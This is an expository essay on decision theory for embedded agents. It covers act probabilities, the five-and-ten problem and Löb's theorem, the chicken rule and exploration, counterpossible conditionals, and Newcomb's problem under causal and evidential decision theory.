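The most common reply is that beliefs and betting rates don't always match. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek (2016) gives the example of his high confidence that he will fall asleep tonight. If someone offered him a million dollars for doing so, he would lie awake in a panic, and his confidence would drop. His attitude to that bet reveals little about what he believes when nobody is offering one. A bet on one's own choice likewise affects the choice, so Hájek rejects Spohn and Levi's shared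 premise that probabilities are betting rates.

Rabinowicz also rejects it, although he concedes that a deliberating agent has no betting rates for her options. He also objects to Spohn's claim about winning at will. The walker may be sure that she can leave the umbrella but unsure whether she will decide to do so after placing the bet. To remove that doubt, she would have to be certain that she is rational. If she can also work out which act is rational, she then assigns that act probability 1, which even the weak thesis forbids.

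Rabinowicz objects to Levi that someone willing to buy a package may not be willing to buy each part. A motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle may be happy to swerve and accelerate, but unwilling to accelerate if he doubts that he will swerve. The walker may likewise be ready to bet and take the umbrella, but wary of the bet on its own. Levi replies that the package is an option in his scenario, so the walker can have no doubt that choosing it will bring about both parts. This is a fair answer about the scenario, but it means that the price measures what the bet is worth to someone who has chosen to win it, which seems a poor measure of how likely she thought the act was beforehand.

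Rabinowicz proposes a better measure. Suppose the walker agrees to a price and prize for a bet that she will leave the umbrella, and the other party then decides whether she must buy the bet or sell it. She has no idea which it will be, so the agreement gives her no motive to leave the umbrella or to take it. Suppose she also judges such agreements by their worst expected result. If the prize is 10 and her probability of leaving the umbrella is 0.3, a price of 4 gives an expected result of 3 − 4 = −1 if she has to buy. At a price of 2, she expects to lose 1 if she has to sell. She expects no loss either way only at a price of 3, so the price she accepts, divided by the prize, gives her probability. Rabinowicz admits that such complete ignorance is rare, and that any hint about what the other party wants would give her a motive again.

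Hájek disputes several other steps in Levi's argument. A rational agent can doubt her own rationality, so she need not be certain that she will choose well. Even if she is certain of this, she may not know which option is the rational one, since agents often deliberate to find that out. He also objects to Levi's use of "option", because someone who is sure he will choose the red wine can still choose the white.

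The decision theorist James Joyce accepts part of the case against act probabilities. He agrees that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning. But in a passage quoted in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), he points out that the standard formulas already block it, because an act's probability does not enter into its own expected utility. He rejects Spohn's inference that act probabilities have no place in the theory because they play no part in evaluating acts. On his account, an agent's beliefs about what she is deciding are among the causes of her action, and she regards an act as under her control because she is confident that deciding on it will bring it about. He also rejects the argument from betting, since a probability that bets cannot measure may still exist.

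An agent's beliefs about its own choices would be peculiar, because the agent could change them without learning anything new. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, accepts this and holds that deliberating agents are free to believe what they want about their own immediate acts. Believing that one is deciding on an act helps to make that belief true, so the belief is evidence for itself.

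Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, think the dispute is largely about words. Frank Ramsey's 1926 theory defines a degree of belief as a disposition to choose certain gambles, so an agent cannot have one about the choice she is making. Joyce allows such beliefs because he counts an intention as partly a belief. Both sides agree that a deliberating agent does not settle what she will do by consulting evidence about her own habits. Liu and Price are persuasive about what "belief" means in the two theories. But a ban on act probabilities would also rule out probabilities for other events, some of which nobody would call intentions.

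### What an embedded agent would have to give up

An agent can compare acts without assigning them probabilities. Spohn favours a model by Peter Fishburn in which each act has its own probability distribution over consequences but the acts have no probabilities. Rabinowicz adds that evidential decision theory can also do without act probabilities if it treats the probability of a consequence given an act as basic, instead of defining it as a ratio that includes the act's own probability. However, Fishburn's model is much harder to derive from preferences than Savage's.

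The ban extends to every event that depends probabilistically on the agent's act. If *E* is such an event, its probability determines that of the act *A*:

$$P(A)=\frac{P(E)-P(E\mid \text{not }A)}{P(E\mid A)-P(E\mid \text{not }A)}$$

In the slot machine case with dummy levers, the technician's sign makes the player's pull match his coin toss. Heads therefore has probability 1 given left and 0 given right, so if she assigns ½ to heads, the formula gives ½ for pulling left. Under the strong thesis, she cannot assign a probability to pulling left while she is choosing. She would then have to give up her probability for heads, even though she knows the coin is fair and has already landed. In a similar case from Hájek, he believes his twin will choose as he does, so the thesis would leave him with no probability for the twin's choice. An agent with many copies would likewise have no probability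 for what any of them does.

Spohn accepts that the ban spreads in this way. Levi argues that Newcomb's problem, which has the same structure, is then not a proper decision problem. One could say the same of the player's problem, since she hardly chooses if the sign always determines her pull. That is harder to argue if the sign works only nine times in ten. Heads then has probability 0.9 given left and 0.1 given right, and the formula still gives a probability of ½ for pulling left.

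The ban would also favor conditioning over intervening. The player's chance of winning given that she pulls left is 0.8, and she can treat that number as basic. If her pull does not follow the sign, the chance is 0.5, but calculating this means averaging over heads and tails, which requires the probability of heads that the ban rules out. Hájek argues more generally that causal decision theory needs act probabilities whenever the agent's acts are correlated with the facts that determine their effects. Levi concludes more broadly that the thesis undermines both Jeffrey's theory and causal decision theory in the cases where they disagree.

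Agents with beliefs over whole universes, like those Meulemans and colleagues describe, would lose even more. Each universe gives the agent's next action a probability, which the strong thesis permits if it is conditional on that universe being the true one. But once the agent also gives weights to the universes, the weighted average is an unconditional probability for its action, which the thesis rules out. The agent would have to give up the weights, and with them its way of learning. The thesis would also affect game theory, because Robert Aumann's argument for correlated equilibrium, a generalisation of Nash equilibrium, assumes that players share prior probabilities over everyone's actions, including their own.

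The betting arguments are too weak to justify giving up so much, since they rely on a link between belief and betting that already fails for falling asleep. A theory of embedded choice may therefore use act probabilities, as long as it never treats the fact that an act is likely as a reason to do it. Act probabilities can still matter indirectly, because in some problems a growing inclination towards an act is evidence about what the act would cause. Joyce (2009) argues in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* that the agent should take this evidence into account before acting.

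The weak thesis is harder to dismiss, because the Jeffrey–Bolker framework itself assigns no desirability to an option with probability zero. Once the walker is certain that she will take the umbrella, "I leave it at home" has no desirability, so she has nothing to compare her choice with. An agent that can prove what it will do has the same problem before it acts.

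## What would happen if the agent chose otherwise

To compare two acts, an agent needs to know what would follow from each, but it will perform only one. Its belief about the other is a counterfactual, a claim about what would happen if the agent did something it does not do. The walker can read her counterfactuals off the umbrella table, but an embedded agent has to derive them from a model that also covers its own behaviour, and that model may already imply which act it will choose.

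### Acts with probability zero

One way to work out what to expect from an act is to condition on it. The probability of a result *B* given an act *A* is

$$P(B\mid A)=\frac{P(A\text{ and }B)}{P(A)}$$

If the agent is certain that it will not perform *A*, both P(A) and P(A and B) are zero, so the formula gives 0/0 and the act gets no score rather than a bad one. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a standard Bayesian agent has this problem as soon as it knows its own source code. Standard probability theory gives every logical truth probability 1, and the output of a deterministic program is a logical truth.

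*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), which proposes a rival to causal and evidential decision theory, formalises the evidential theory so that it skips any act with probability zero. This avoids dividing by zero when conditioning on such an act, but it leads to strange advice. Someone who is certain that she will take a $1 bill instead of a $100 bill has only that act left to consider, so she takes the $1.

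The obvious remedy is to require a grain of uncertainty, meaning that the agent's beliefs give every available act some positive probability after every history. The self-predicting agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe need something like this, since they evaluate acts by conditioning on them. The condition is plausible because no physical agent can be completely sure that its hardware will work. Every conditional probability is then defined, but nothing ensures that its value is sensible.

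In Yudkowsky and Soares's Cosmic Ray Problem, an agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, in which case she will need a $1,000 hospital check-up. An evidential reasoner who believes that she practically always takes the $1 concludes that if she takes the $100, a ray must have hit her. She therefore values taking the $100 at $100 − $1,000 = −$900, and takes the $1.

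Whether this happens depends on how sure she is of what she will do. Suppose a ray strikes once in a million choices, and let *q* be her probability of taking the $100 when none does. If *q* is small, the probability of a ray given that she takes the $100 is about 10⁻⁶/(q + 10⁻⁶). The $100 looks better than the $1 only if this probability is below 9.9%, which requires *q* to be above roughly nine in a million. She takes the $100 if *q* is above that threshold and the $1 if it is below, and either way her experience confirms that she is the sort of person who makes that choice. Two agents with the same preferences, facing the same bills and the same rays, can therefore settle on different acts without either seeing evidence of a mistake.

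### The five-and-ten problem

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent uses a valid proof to reach an odd opinion of itself, similar to the one the cosmic ray victim starts with. *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (Fallenstein 2013), a workshop note, discusses the problem, and Demski and Garrabrant give the version below. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants only money. *A* is the output of the agent's program, and *U* is the output of the program for its world, which is also the agent's payoff. Each program can refer to the code of both through quining, a standard programming technique.

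```
Agent A:
    go through all proofs up to the time limit
        if one proves "(A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y)"
        for some payoffs x > y:  return 5
    return 10

Universe U:
    if A = 5:   return 5
    if A = 10:  return 10
```

The agent looks for a proof that the 5 pays more, and takes the 10 if it finds none. Such a proof exists even though the 10 pays more, so an agent with enough time finds it and takes the 5.

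Two facts about logic explain why. The first is that the arrow, the logician's "if … then", is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. If *A* is 5, then "A = 10 → U = 0" and "A = 10 → U = 1,000,000" are both true, because *A* is not 10.

The other is Löb's theorem, which concerns formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. Write □P for "the system can prove P". If the system can prove that P is true provided that P is provable, then it can prove P outright:

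$$\Box(\Box P\rightarrow P)\rightarrow\Box P$$

Löb showed that a system can prove □P → P (if P is provable, then P is true) only for sentences P that it proves anyway. This is surprising, because one would like a system to prove this for every sentence. His proof assumes that the system proves □P → P and uses a self-referential sentence *L*, equivalent to □L → P.

1. If *L* is provable, then "□L → P" is provable. The system can also verify that it has a proof of *L*, so □L is provable. Together these yield a proof of P. Hence □L → □P.
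2. By assumption □P → P, so □L → P.
3. But "□L → P" is equivalent to *L*, so the system has just proved *L*. It can therefore prove □L, and from that and step 2 it proves P.

Now let P be the sentence "(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0)". The agent can reason about its own code as follows:

1. Assume that P is provable.
2. The agent's search then finds a proof of P. Since 5 is more than 0, the program returns 5, so A = 5.
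3. Given A = 5, the universe returns 5. The first half of P is true.
4. Since *A* is not 10, the second half of P is true as well.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. Steps 1 to 4 use only the code of the two programs, so the system can carry them out and prove □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
7. The agent finds this proof and takes the 5.

Every line of this proof is correct. The agent does take the 5, so "A = 10 → U = 0" is true, but it has no bearing on what the agent would have received for taking the 10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* reduces the agent's rule to "if I can prove I will take $5, then I'll take $5". The mistake, as with act probabilities, is to treat the fact that one will do something as a reason to do it.

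Step 2 has drawn an objection. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* points out that a proof may exist without being the first one the agent finds. A search that stops at the first comparison of the two acts might hit on an honest proof that the 10 pays more. This is right about such a search, but in the code above only a proof in favor of the 5 stops the search, so the honest proof cannot get in the way. (The agent does need enough time. Löb's theorem ignores the length of proofs, but Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version for reasoners with limited resources.)

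Demski and Garrabrant admit that treating the two bills differently in the code is a slight cheat. If the agent instead searches for proofs from shortest to longest and acts on the first comparison it proves, it takes the 10, because the honest proof follows directly from the universe's code. But if we make that code more convoluted without changing its output, the honest proof gets longer, while a spurious proof can avoid the convoluted part, so the agent may find the spurious one first.

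Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, worked out exactly when this sort of agent fails. (UDT is updateless decision theory, in which the agent picks the policy that would have seemed best in advance.) His agent has a list of possible payoffs for each act, goes down each list, and records the first payoff it can prove. It knows the order of its lists and has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a statement is provable. Apart from how it breaks ties, its choice depends only on the true payoffs and the first entry on each list. If the list for the 10 starts with 0 and the list for the 5 starts with 5, it takes the 5. This is because if the agent could prove that it will not take the 10, it could prove any payoff for the 10, so it would record the 0 at the top of the list and not take the 10. The agent can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem again,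 it can prove that it will not take the 10. If the list for the 10 starts with 10 instead, the agent takes the 10.

### Why more thinking does not correct the error

Thinking for longer doesn't help the agent, because the spurious proof contains no mistake and a longer search only makes the agent more likely to find it. Making the agent uncertain about its situation often fails too. An agent that is 95% sure it faces a five-and-ten problem can still make the usual error when it reasons about the case in which it does.

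Experience doesn't help either, since the agent never takes the 10 and so never sees what it pays. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, found that the same problem arises without any proofs about the choice. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a simulated betting market. Garrabrant imagines a trader who owns most of the money in the market and bets on what each bill will pay if the agent takes it. The trader bets accurately on the 5 and absurdly low on the 10. The agent follows the market's prices and takes the 5. The trader loses nothing on the accurate bet, and the bet on the 10 is void because the agent didn't take it. The trader keeps its money and can do the same in the next round.

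This shows that some logical inductors go wrong, but not that all do. The general fault it identifies is that a market, or any other learning method, corrects only the beliefs it tests, and the agent's choices determine which beliefs about its acts are tested.

### Forcing the agent to explore

If the problem is that the agent never tries the 10, one solution is epsilon-exploration, in which the agent takes each act with at least a small probability ε, whatever it thinks of the act. Garrabrant shows that this fixes his example. The absurd bets now lose money whenever the agent explores, and in the long run the agent takes the 5 in at most a fraction ε of the rounds.

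The agent must be unable to predict when it will explore. Otherwise it could treat exploring as a separate situation and learn nothing from it about its ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest making the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do.

Exploring at random is dangerous because some acts are disastrous even once, and an agent that makes millions of choices will eventually try them. A deeper problem is that an act can have different consequences as a random deviation than as a habit. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an explorer applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character and wants someone who would not steal even if he could get away with it. A theft that comes from a rare random impulse may be profitable, because the interviewer could not have predicted it or sees no point in punishing a one-off.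 But the interviewer would not hire an applicant with a settled disposition to steal. By exploring, the applicant learns how profitable unpredictable theft is, which is the wrong basis for deciding whether to be a thief.

Garrabrant has a version with bills, in which the agent also gets a large reward for being predictable as a taker of the 5. Say that this bonus is 100 times the probability that a predictor gives to the agent's taking the 5. The predictor knows the agent's habits but not when it will explore, and the agent takes its less usual bill 1% of the time:

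| The agent's habit | Payoff in rounds when it takes the 5 | Payoff in rounds when it takes the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Take the 5 | 5 + 99 = 104 | 10 + 99 = 109 |
| Take the 10 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 10 + 1 = 11 |

Whatever its habit, the agent observes that the 10 pays 5 more, so it learns to take the 10 and ends up with about 11 a round instead of about 104. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors, Oesterheld and Skalse, 2021) proves more generally that value-based reinforcement learners, programs that learn from trial and error how much each action is worth, can only settle on a ratifiable policy, meaning one that chooses only actions that are optimal given that policy. The habit of taking the 5 is not ratifiable, because an agent with that habit would gain 5 by deviating. Decision theories disagree about whether this makes it a bad habit, and the data from exploration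 cannot settle the disagreement, since they measure only what deviations pay.

### Doing whatever one proves one will not do

In the proof-based setting, there is a more drastic repair, which Vladimir Nesov devised. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, builds it into an agent with three steps:

1. If the formal system proves that the agent will not take some act, take that act at once.
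2. Otherwise, find for each act a payoff that the system proves would follow from it.
3. Take the act with the highest payoff.

The first step is nicknamed "playing chicken with the universe". If the system proved that the agent will not take the 10, the agent would take the 10, and the system would have proved a falsehood. A sound system proves no falsehoods, so it contains no such proof. This rules out the spurious payoffs, because a system that could prove both "A = 10 → U = 10" and "A = 10 → U = 0" could also prove that *A* is not 10. The only provable payoff for taking the 10 is therefore the correct one, and the agent takes the 10. The agent never has to act on the rule, but having it makes the agent's choice unprovable within the agent's own formal system. Someone reasoning in a stronger system can still work out what the agent will do.

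Benson-Tilsen proves that, for agents of his type, only one order of search guarantees the best available payoff whatever the payoffs turn out to be. It puts the highest possible payoff (or a made-up infinite one) at the top of every list. This has the same effect as the chicken rule, because if the agent could prove that it will not take some act, it would assign that act the top payoff.

But he is not happy with the result. The agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and it might delete the rule if it could rewrite its code. The rule also works poorly with probabilities. The natural analogue takes any act as soon as its probability is zero, but in one framework for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, this may only raise the probability to an infinitesimal. The guarantee also depends on the formal system being sound. If it is not, the first step could make the agent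 do something terrible for no reason.

*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* raises a different objection. Imagine an agent that always pictures a number just before choosing it, and only then. From a brain scan, we might prove that it will picture 5 without first proving anything about its choice. If it chose 10, it would have pictured 10, which contradicts what we proved, and any payoff follows from a contradiction. The post concludes that the chicken rule does not help, because the proof starts from what the agent pictures, not what it chooses. But a proof that choosing 10 leads to a contradiction is also a proof that the agent will not choose 10. Slepnev's oracle detects every such proof, so the rule covers this case. The objection works only against agents with a limited search, which may find the absurd payoff without taking the one further step of proving that they will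 not choose 10. The post is right, though, that the rule prevents one kind of bad counterfactual without defining a good one.

The lack of a definition shows when the agent evaluates another program. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein describe a procedure that goes through outcomes from best to worst and returns the first act that provably leads to the outcome being considered. The procedure works when applied to itself, for much the same reason as the chicken rule. They then use it to find the best act for a program that always outputs Low, where High, Med and Low have payoffs of 3, 2 and 1. The program provably does not output Med, so "if it outputs Med, the payoff is 3" is provable. If the procedure considers Med before High, it recommends Med.

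Keeping the agent's source code out of the proof search also blocks the Löbian argument, because step 2 then fails. According to a comment on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, this brings back the barrier between the agent and its world. The barrier is harmless if the agent is alone with two bills, but not if it needs to recognise its copies.

### Supposing what is logically impossible

All of these repairs avoid the question of what would happen if the agent chose otherwise, which one could try to answer directly. If a deterministic program outputs 5, its code makes it impossible for it to output 10. A conditional with an impossible first part is called a counterpossible. On the standard account, due to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, a counterfactual is true if its second part holds in the possible worlds most like ours in which its first part holds. If there are no such worlds, the counterfactual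 is trivially true. On this account, it is true that if Thomas Hobbes had squared the circle, we would have been surprised, but also that if he had, sick children in Afghanistan would have recovered. An agent can't use this account to choose between acts, because every impossible act would lead to every outcome, as in a spurious proof.

Some counterpossibles seem better than others. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of P = NP, the conjecture that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The claim that much of the internet's cryptography would fail if P = NP were true seems reasonable even to someone who has a proof that P and NP differ.

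Several philosophers therefore add impossible worlds to the possible ones. Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, object that earlier systems treat all impossibilities alike. If gold had atomic number 50, it would presumably still be a metal, and we reach that conclusion by ordinary logic even though gold could not have had that number. So Huang and Wen sort worlds into three layers. The first holds the worlds that are really possible. The second holds worlds that violate the essential nature of things but obey classical logic. The third holds worlds where logic itself fails and each sentence, however complex, is true or false by stipulation. A selection function picks the worlds relevant to a given supposition. An extension of the system requires the function to pick at least one world, so that no conditional is true merely because there are no worlds to check it against.

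This logic removes the trivial truths, and Huang and Wen prove that it is sound, complete and decidable. It leaves the hard part of the five-and-ten problem unsolved. If "the agent outputs 10" belongs in the third layer, where sentences have arbitrary truth values, nothing makes the universe return 10. If we put it in the second layer by letting some fact of arithmetic vary, ordinary reasoning still works, but we must say which fact varies and what else changes with it. The selection function has to specify both, and the constraints on it do not determine the answer.

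Yudkowsky and Soares's theory tells the agent to suppose that its decision function has a different output, so they need a way to work out what would follow. They want an operator that revises a probability distribution to fit a given logical sentence, even a false one, but say it is not clear how to define one. They instead assume that the agent receives a graph of how logical facts depend on each other. The agent can then set its function's output by intervention, much as Sjölander describes replacing a variable's equation with a constant in a causal model.

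Soares and Fallenstein explain why drawing this graph is hard. It must show that two programs compute the same function even if one is written in another programming language or is deliberately obscure. It must also cover partial dependence, such as an opponent who copies the agent 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise, or one who relies on a rough model of the agent without referring to its code. They doubt that a satisfactory general method exists.

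### The hole in the problem

This seems easy from the outside, where anyone can read the universe's code and see that an agent that takes the 10 gets 10. Demski and Garrabrant think this is because we stated the problem first and supplied an agent afterwards. If one agent does badly, we can plug in another and look at the payoff. A problem that accepts different agents already has a hole in its world for the agent, and cutting that hole "is most of the work". A Cartesian frame has the hole too, since it gives an outcome for every combination of row and column. Emmy's world doesn't come with a hole for her, and she can't observe how its outcomes depend on her choice, because she only sees the outcome of the choice she makes.

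Benson-Tilsen says that his agent could avoid spurious proofs by working out what each possible policy would earn in its place. He does not use this method because it requires already knowing every place where the agent occurs, and he wants to understand agents that find their own copies by deduction.

Perhaps there are no correct counterfactuals for the agent to discover. Yudkowsky and Soares compare hypotheticals to notes on scratch paper. The agent constructs them from its beliefs and uses them to rank its acts, but they are not beliefs themselves and do not describe worlds that exist independently of anyone's mind. Demski and Garrabrant reply that calling counterfactuals subjective does not remove the puzzle. People reliably take the larger bill, so they must be doing something right that nobody has written down.

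Both sides are partly right, because an agent doesn't need all its answers to be correct. Demski and Garrabrant mention a person who knows she will take the $10 and thinks, "If I took the $5, I'd have to be blind!" This is absurd but harmless, since she takes the $10 anyway. An absurdly low opinion of the better bill is harmful, because it keeps the agent from ever finding out that it is wrong. Absurdly high opinions are less dangerous for an agent that learns by trying things, provided that it survives the trial. The chicken rule and Benson-Tilsen's order of search both use this asymmetry by treating an act that the agent has ruled out as if it were the best one. So the scratch-paper view is right that many different hypotheticals would serve equally well.

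We need some standard to judge whether an agent's hypotheticals serve it well. To say that an agent that takes a $5 bill over a $10 bill has bad hypotheticals, we compare its payoff with what another agent would get in its place, and that comparison is itself a counterfactual. With one agent and two bills, nobody disputes the answer. If a copy of the agent is choosing in the next room, the answer depends on whether we replace only the agent or the copy as well.

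## Acts as causes and acts as evidence

Suppose Emmy plays the prisoner's dilemma once against an exact copy of herself in the next room. She has proof that the copy uses the same decision procedure and has the same information. As before, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. If Emmy supposes that her own choice changes and the copy's does not, she gains 1 by defecting, whatever the copy does. If she supposes that both choices change together, she gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Her choice does not cause the copy's, but it is excellent evidence of it. Causal and evidential decision theory disagree about whether that evidence should count in her decision.

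### Newcomb's problem

Most of the debate concerns a problem that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A predictor examines you and then prepares two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expects you to take only that box, and nothing if it expects you to take both. You then choose, knowing all this and how often the predictor is right.

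| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) spells out conditions that most versions of Newcomb's problem leave implicit. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. It fills the boxes before you have time to think, and it is equally accurate about people who take one box and people who take both. Once you take your own choice into account, nothing else you know about yourself should change how likely you think the prediction is to be right, because otherwise you would have better evidence than the predictor's record.

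Nozick found people about evenly divided, "with large numbers thinking that the opposing half is just being silly". In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39% favoured taking both boxes and 31% favoured taking one.

### Two ways to weigh the states

The theories differ in a single term. Let the states *s* be facts that the act does not affect, such as the contents of the opaque box. Causal decision theory (CDT) weights each state by its probability before the choice, and evidential decision theory (EDT) weights it by its probability given the act:

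$$\text{CDT: }\sum_{s}P(s)\,u(a,s)\qquad\qquad \text{EDT: }\sum_{s}P(s\mid a)\,u(a,s)$$

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* that Savage's theory needs a probability to weight each result of each act, but does not settle whether to get these probabilities causally or evidentially. Anyone using the theory must decide this first.

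Suppose the predictor is right with probability 0.9. EDT then gives:

- One box: 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000
- Both boxes: 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

Let *p* be your probability that the opaque box is full. Under CDT, taking only the opaque box is worth 1,000,000*p* and taking both boxes is worth 1,000,000*p* + 1,000. Taking both is better by $1,000 whatever *p* is, so the predictor's accuracy doesn't affect CDT's recommendation.

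The predictor's accuracy does matter to EDT. With accuracy *R*, taking one box looks better when 1,000,000*R* > 1,000,000(1 − *R*) + 1,000, or *R* > 0.5005. If the opaque box could hold only ten times as much as the transparent one, the threshold would be 0.55. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. Neal thinks he was wrong about what people would do, and an evidential theorist would still take one box at 60%.

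### A predictor that someone could build

The problem is less far-fetched than it seems because the threshold is so low. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, has written that no real person will ever face it. Neal replies by describing a predictor that a rich, unscrupulous person could build today. It sorts people into categories by facts such as birthplace, education and brain volume, and bases its predictions on how often people in each category take one box.

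Suppose 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. If the predictor always guesses the more common choice in a category, it correctly predicts 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. It can equalise these rates by predicting one box for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 14% of people in the larger one. It then correctly predicts 77% of both one-boxers and two-boxers.

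To learn these rates, the predictor must first run fake trials on people who believe it already has a good record. The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky did something like this in 1992, when they told 40 people that a program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers in the session. 65% took one box. The program did not exist, but the researchers found afterwards that a simple rule applied to those answers would have been right about 70% of the time. They chose the rule to fit the same 40 people, so it would probably do worse on others. But with the study's prizes of 20 and 250 points, the theories recommend different choices at any accuracy above 54%.

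Ensuring that participants don't know too much is harder. If a participant knows her category and how often the predictor expects people in it to take one box, she already has a probability that the million is there, and her choice does not change it. EDT then also favors taking both boxes. Neal shows that if she has no idea which category she is in, her confidence in the prediction should equal the predictor's overall accuracy, whichever choice she makes. But a real participant may think she is unusual for her category, perhaps because she has just thought of a clever argument. Neal concedes that whether a real set-up would meet the condition is an empirical question, but he needs only a case that we can imagine without magic.

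### Coupled beliefs

An agent's act can also be evidence about players who are merely similar to it. Suppose Emmy thinks two universes are equally likely. In one, each player independently cooperates with probability 0.9, and in the other, each independently cooperates with probability 0.1.

If Emmy cooperates, Bayes' rule raises her probability for the cooperative universe from 0.5 to 0.9. If she defects, it falls to 0.1. Writing *C* for cooperation and *D* for defection, her probabilities for the other player's cooperation are

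$$P(\text{other }C\mid \text{I }C)=0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$$

$$P(\text{other }C\mid \text{I }D)=0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.1=0.18$$

EDT therefore values cooperating at 0.82 × 2 = 1.64 and defecting at 0.18 × 3 + 0.82 × 1 = 1.36. CDT uses the probability before the choice, which is 0.5, so it values cooperating at 0.5 × 2 = 1 and defecting at 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.

EDT favors cooperating only because Emmy doesn't know which universe she is in. If she knew, her act would give her no further evidence about the other player, and both theories would favor defecting. Defecting yields 2.8 and cooperating 1.8 in the cooperative universe, and in the other they yield 1.2 and 0.2.

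More generally, let *p* be the probability that the other player cooperates if Emmy does, and *q* the probability that it cooperates if she defects. Cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q*. EDT therefore favors cooperating when

$$p-q>\tfrac12$$

The difference between the conditional probabilities is 1 for an exact copy and 0.64 in the example. If the two universes had cooperation rates of 0.8 and 0.2 instead, the conditional probabilities would be 0.68 and 0.32, and EDT would favor defecting. With rates *c* and 1 − *c*, the difference is (2*c* − 1)², so *c* must exceed about 0.854 for EDT to favor cooperating. EDT can therefore favor defecting even when the resemblance is quite strong.

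Meulemans and colleagues trace such beliefs to functional similarity between agents. Two agents may have a common origin, like organisms that share genes or programs built on one base model, or they may have arrived separately at the same solution to a problem. Let w(λ) be the prior probability of a universe, and let w(π) and w(ν) be the prior probabilities of its policy and its environment. The degree of similarity is

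$$S(\lambda)=\log_2\frac{w(\lambda)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}$$

In Emmy's case, each universe, each policy and each environment has probability ½, so *S* is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. If she instead gave ¼ to each of the four combinations of policy and environment, *S* would be 0 and she would learn nothing about the other player from her act. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent with such uncoupled beliefs behaves just like a dualistic one. *S* is still 1 bit when the rates are 0.8 and 0.2, although EDT then favors defecting. *S* measures how closely the policies are linked, whereas Emmy's decision depends on how much she can learn about them from a single act.

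### The argument from dominance

The usual case for taking both boxes goes as follows:

1. The million is already in the opaque box or it is not, and your choice has no effect on which.
2. If it is there, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more.
3. If it is not there, taking both boxes also pays $1,000 more.
4. If one act is better in every state, and the acts do not affect the states, you should choose that act.
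5. So you should take both boxes.

Evidential theorists reject the fourth premise. Both sides agree that dominance reasoning can fail, as it does in the smoker's decision whether to quit. Causal theorists accept it when the acts do not affect the states. Evidential theorists also require that the acts not be evidence about the states, and in Newcomb's problem they are. The premise therefore assumes most of what the argument is meant to prove.

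Nozick supported it with a story in which a friend stands behind the opaque box and can see inside. She isn't allowed to speak, but you know she wants you to take both boxes either way, so it seems perverse not to. Ahmed answers a similar argument by saying that a person who learns the contents faces a new problem, because her choice is no longer evidence about them. On his view, it can be rational to take one box before learning the contents and both after.

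Neal objects that this would lead evidential theorists to pay for information even when they would make the same choice whatever they learned. Emmy's case supports him. Suppose she can pay to learn which universe she is in. She will defect either way, so she expects 0.5 × 2.8 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 2, compared with 1.64 from cooperating without the information. EDT therefore lets her pay up to 0.36 and then defect, although she could have defected without paying. An evidential theorist can reply that the information does change her choice, since she would otherwise have cooperated. But she would switch to defecting whichever universe she learned she was in, which is hard to defend.

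In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, an evidential agent usually prefers not to have information. Someone who looks into the opaque box will take both boxes whatever she sees, so Everitt and colleagues conclude that an evidential agent will avoid looking. With a 90% accurate predictor, an agent who thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both expects $501,000 if she looks, against $900,000 from taking one box unseen. She would pay $500 to look only if she was already about 99.94% sure that she would otherwise take one box, because only then would the opaque box be likely enough to contain the $1 million. The value of information to an evidential agent can therefore depend on how probable she thinks her own act is.

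### The greater wealth of one-boxers

The best-known argument on the other side has the nickname "Why ain'cha rich?":

1. Most people who take one box leave with $1,000,000, and most who take both leave with $1,000.
2. You have no reason to think that you are an exception.
3. You should choose as the people who end up richer do.
4. So you should take one box.

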